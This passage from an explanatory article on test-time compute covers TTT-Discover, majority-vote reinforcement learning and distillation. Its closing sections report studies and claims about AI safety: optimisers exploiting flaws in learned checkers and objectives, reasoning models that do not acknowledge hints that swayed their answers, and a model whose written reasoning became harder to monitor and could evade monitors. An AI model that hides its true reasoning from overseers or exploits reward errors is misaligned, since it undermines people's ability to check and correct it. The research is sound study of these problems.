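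A learned checker can do better than a vote, but it also makes errors. Snell and colleagues first tried one trained on GPT-4's solutions, but even best-of-N selection among PaLM 2's solutions easily exploited its errors, as an optimiser exploits a critic's. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) also reports that such checkers often score answers inaccurately when the answers come from a different model than the one that produced their training data.

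### Training on the test problem itself

A system can also update the model's weights while it works on one problem. This is the opposite of amortization, since the training serves a single query. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on problems where a program can score every candidate solution. Their method, TTT-Discover, works as follows:

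1. Choose eight starting points from a store of earlier solutions.
2. Sample 64 attempts to improve on each, 512 in all.
3. Run and score every attempt, and add the results to the store.
4. Update the weights to make the highest-scoring attempts more likely.
5. Repeat until 50 rounds are complete, then return the best solution found.

The first step uses a version of AlphaZero's selection rule, with the best score reached from a solution in place of the average. In the fourth step, TTT-Discover also favours the best attempts by maximising the logarithm of the mean of exp(βR), where R is the reward, whereas standard reinforcement learning maximises the mean of R. If four attempts score 1, 1, 1 and 2, and β is 3, the best one receives 87 per cent of the weight in the update, compared with 40 per cent if attempts were weighted by reward alone. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its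 original weights.

One run samples about 400 million tokens and costs around $500. The table compares it with drawing 25,600 independent samples from the unchanged model.

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | 25,600 samples, no training | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
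| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Graphics-processor program, H100 (microseconds, lower) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Programming contest, fishing-net problem (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

The two systems drew the same number of samples, but TTT-Discover also needed computation to update the model's weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on the graphics-processor problem. In their own timing, independent sampling reached a runtime of 5,352 microseconds. Building on earlier solutions without training reduced this to 2,061 microseconds, training without building on them reached 5,274, and the full method reached 1,203. Most of the improvement therefore came from building on earlier solutions, and training helped substantially only when combined with it.

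The mathematical results are easy to verify because each is a step function that proves a bound, and anyone can evaluate it at a finite set of points. For the other problems, even an exact score can leave out something that matters. Experts who reviewed the graphics-processor program warned that its low-precision numbers could cause instability in full workloads. A biologist who reviewed a result on cleaning up gene-expression data said that a better score may not give more biological insight.

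TTT-Discover needs a score that rises gradually, but a formal proof is either valid or not. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, handles this by generating a series of easier problems related to the one it has to solve and training on those, according to Yuksekgonul and colleagues.

### Training on a majority vote

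When no program can score the answers, some systems set the reward by majority vote. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model samples many answers to an unlabelled question and is trained with a reward for those that match the most common answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OptPO*, reduced the number of samples by stopping as soon as the vote was clear. If each sample gives the correct answer with probability p and the question has m possible answers, every vote by which the leader is ahead of the runner-up multiplies the odds in its favour by

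κ = p(m − 1)/(1 − p).

With p = 0.4 and four options, κ is 2. A confidence of 95 per cent requires odds of 19 to 1, so the leading option must be five votes ahead. With p = 0.7, κ is 7 and a two-vote lead is enough. The researchers added safeguards, including a minimum number of samples.

With one training algorithm, OptPO cut the tokens that a small Qwen model used on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 262 million to 144 million. Average accuracy was 26.6 per cent, compared with 25.9 for ordinary TTRL. Both scores are close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so many of the majority answers were probably wrong. OptPO also halved the tokens that a larger Qwen model used on MATH-500, the MATH problems described earlier, but accuracy was 78.1 per cent, compared with 80.3 for TTRL.

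The formula also assumes that the correct answer is the most frequent one. The 95 per cent therefore measures confidence in the outcome of the vote, and only if that assumption holds does it also measure confidence that the answer is correct.

When the majority answer is wrong, training rewards it, so it gets more votes in the next round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the majority is wrong much more often as problems get harder, and proposes giving more weight to votes that an external tool has verified.

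A wrong label does less damage when the wrong answers are scattered, an effect that *TRUER* (2026) calls a "lucky hit". Suppose the most common answer among ten samples is wrong and becomes the label. Three samples give that answer, two give the right answer and five give various other wrong answers. Training wrongly rewards the first three and wrongly withholds reward from the two that were right, but it correctly gives the other five no reward. If eight samples had agreed on the wrong answer and two had been right, all ten rewards would have been wrong.

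*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems during TTRL. Across three models and two benchmarks, the models already answered 44.5 per cent of problems reliably before training. They learned to solve only 0.7 per cent of the problems during training, while their accuracy fell on 21.6 per cent. Accuracy rarely recovered on problems where it had fallen.

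Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on some problems falls. If accuracy rises from 60 to 100 per cent on one problem and falls from 30 to zero on another, the average rises from 45 to 50. For the smallest Llama model tested, accuracy fell on 53.8 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, yet the overall score rose from 43.9 to 52.1. For Qwen3-4B, which already answered most problems reliably, accuracy fell on only 0.8 per cent of problems.

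The majority answer often changes from step to step early in training, then settles. Lin and colleagues used this pattern as a warning sign, which they could detect without correct labels. They reduced the rewards while the answer was unstable and skipped some updates once a contested answer had settled. These two measures cut the share of declining problems for the Llama model from 60.2 to 28.0 per cent.

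### Distilling the reasoning

TTRL is a form of distillation because it trains the model to give in one attempt the answer that used to take a vote among dozens of attempts. Developers can distil longer procedures in the same way, by collecting solutions that passed a check and then training a model to give the final answers directly or a smaller model to write out the full solutions.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 20 per cent of attempts. With eight attempts and an exact checker, it succeeds 83 per cent of the time. If distillation raises the success rate of a single attempt to 60 per cent, answering once without the checker is 23 points worse than the original system. With the checker, the distilled model reaches 84 per cent in two attempts, a quarter as many as before.

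Training on final answers alone leaves out the reasoning that led to them, and the OptPO experiments suggest how much this reduces accuracy. One method rewarded complete sampled solutions that ended in the majority answer. Another used supervised training, with a published loss that covers only the majority answer given the question. With the same small Qwen model and no early stopping, the first method averaged 72.3 per cent accuracy on MATH-500 and the second 59.7. On AMC, a mathematics competition, they averaged 47.7 and 37.9 per cent. On GPQA, where both were close to guessing, the second method was slightly ahead. The methods also used different learning rates and training signals, so the missing reasoning may explain only part of the difference.

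Distilling full solutions into a smaller model reduces the compute needed for each token but doesn't remove the need for many tokens. The two models in the AIME experiment were trained to reason using solutions generated by stronger models, and they still benefited from budgets of up to 12,000 tokens.

Distillation can also make a later search less likely to find a correct answer. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with the Llama model on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1 per cent of samples while the majority answer was still changing, and in 3.3 per cent after it had settled. If a single problem had those rates, an exact checker would have a 99.7 per cent chance of finding a correct answer among 11 samples before the majority answer settled, and a 31 per cent chance afterwards.

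### Millidge's argument about safety

The choice between amortization and per-query optimisation may also affect how a system can go wrong. Millidge, who calls per-query optimisation "direct optimisation", argues in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* that the two pose different safety problems.

A direct optimiser can examine more options when given more computation, so its behaviour can depart arbitrarily far from what it has done before. A chess search program, for example, needs only the rules and enough computation to find moves that nobody has played. A stronger search also exploits flaws in the objective more thoroughly, so safety depends almost entirely on the objective.

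With unlimited computation, an amortized system would reproduce the distribution of answers in its training data more exactly, rather than find the best possible answer. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 on making advanced AI safe. The training data contain only people's guesses about what such a book might say, so a better model would produce more convincing guesses. If harmful behaviour is rare in the data, a more accurate model should also be safer. The main danger is that the network generalises wrongly to new inputs. Developers can influence its behaviour through the data as well as the objective.

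A commenter on the essay compares two ways of using a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Direct optimisation samples many answers to each query and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, while amortized optimisation trains the language model in advance to produce high-scoring answers. Both can exploit errors in the predicted score, but according to the commenter, experiments found that the damage grows differently in the two cases as optimisation increases.

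One objection is that amortized training can produce a network that searches internally. Millidge accepted that this was possible but thought it would be difficult for the networks of the time, because each pass has a fixed number of steps and no loops. One commenter replied that nobody knows what structure a direct optimiser needs, and that models which imitate goal-directed people may already do something close to search. Another answered that learned rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour. Leela's chess network looks ahead, which shows that a fixed number of layers can represent future moves, but not that the network performs a full search.

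The premise about loops has also weakened. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra. These apply the same layers repeatedly. Language models also have a loop outside the network, since each token they write becomes input to the next pass. Millidge notes that a search could form across these passes, and describes chain-of-thought reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimisation.

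Hybrid systems make the distinction harder to apply. Millidge expects advanced AI to combine both methods, relying mostly on amortization. Commenters point out that a developer can build a planner that uses a language model to suggest steps and predict their results, then picks the steps that best serve a goal. TTT-Discover is a different kind of hybrid. A model trained on existing text proposes solutions, a program scores them, and the scores determine which ones shape the model's next proposals. Its best answer to Erdős' problem was an asymmetric function with 600 pieces, while the previous record was a symmetric function with 95.

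The claim that amortized systems stay close to safe behaviour is also open to dispute, because it depends on what the data contain, and reinforcement learning generates its own data. One commenter argues that with enough computation, reinforcement learning would explore the same unwanted solutions that a direct optimiser finds, and the network would learn any that earned rewards. Developers would then have to remove those solutions from the data, which might be as hard as excluding them from a search.

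Another commenter questions whether measurements on familiar data can predict errors on unfamiliar data, since nobody can list all the situations that may arise. KataGo's network misjudged cyclic groups with high confidence, and more search reduced the error in that case. Staying close to past behaviour is safe only where that behaviour suits the new situation.

### Written reasoning as a means of checking

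Unlike a policy network, which gives no reasons for its output, a reasoning model writes thousands of words before it answers. A person or a second model could read this text and stop a bad decision before the system acts. This works only if the text is faithful, meaning that it reveals what actually influenced the answer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Young added a hint to each question, such as a suggestion of what the user believed, and, when the hint changed a model's answer, checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier studies had found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency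 least often, in 35.5 per cent of cases.

At the lowest rate, even a perfect reader would miss the hint's influence in about 60 per cent of the answers the hint changed. The test covers only planted hints in multiple-choice questions. A model may describe its reasoning more faithfully on a problem it cannot solve without writing out the steps, or less faithfully when it has something to conceal.

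Written reasoning may also be getting harder to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also warned that such models could evade its monitors, but it based this warning largely on tests that instructed them to do so.

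Written reasoning can be useful without being faithful if a reader can check the steps. A formal proof is valid however the model found it, just as a predicted price gives a valid lower bound on the cost of a power dispatch even when the prediction is poor. Arithmetic and programs with good tests can be checked almost as reliably. But if a model recommends hiring one applicant over another, a reader can confirm that the stated reasons are true without learning whether they determined the choice.
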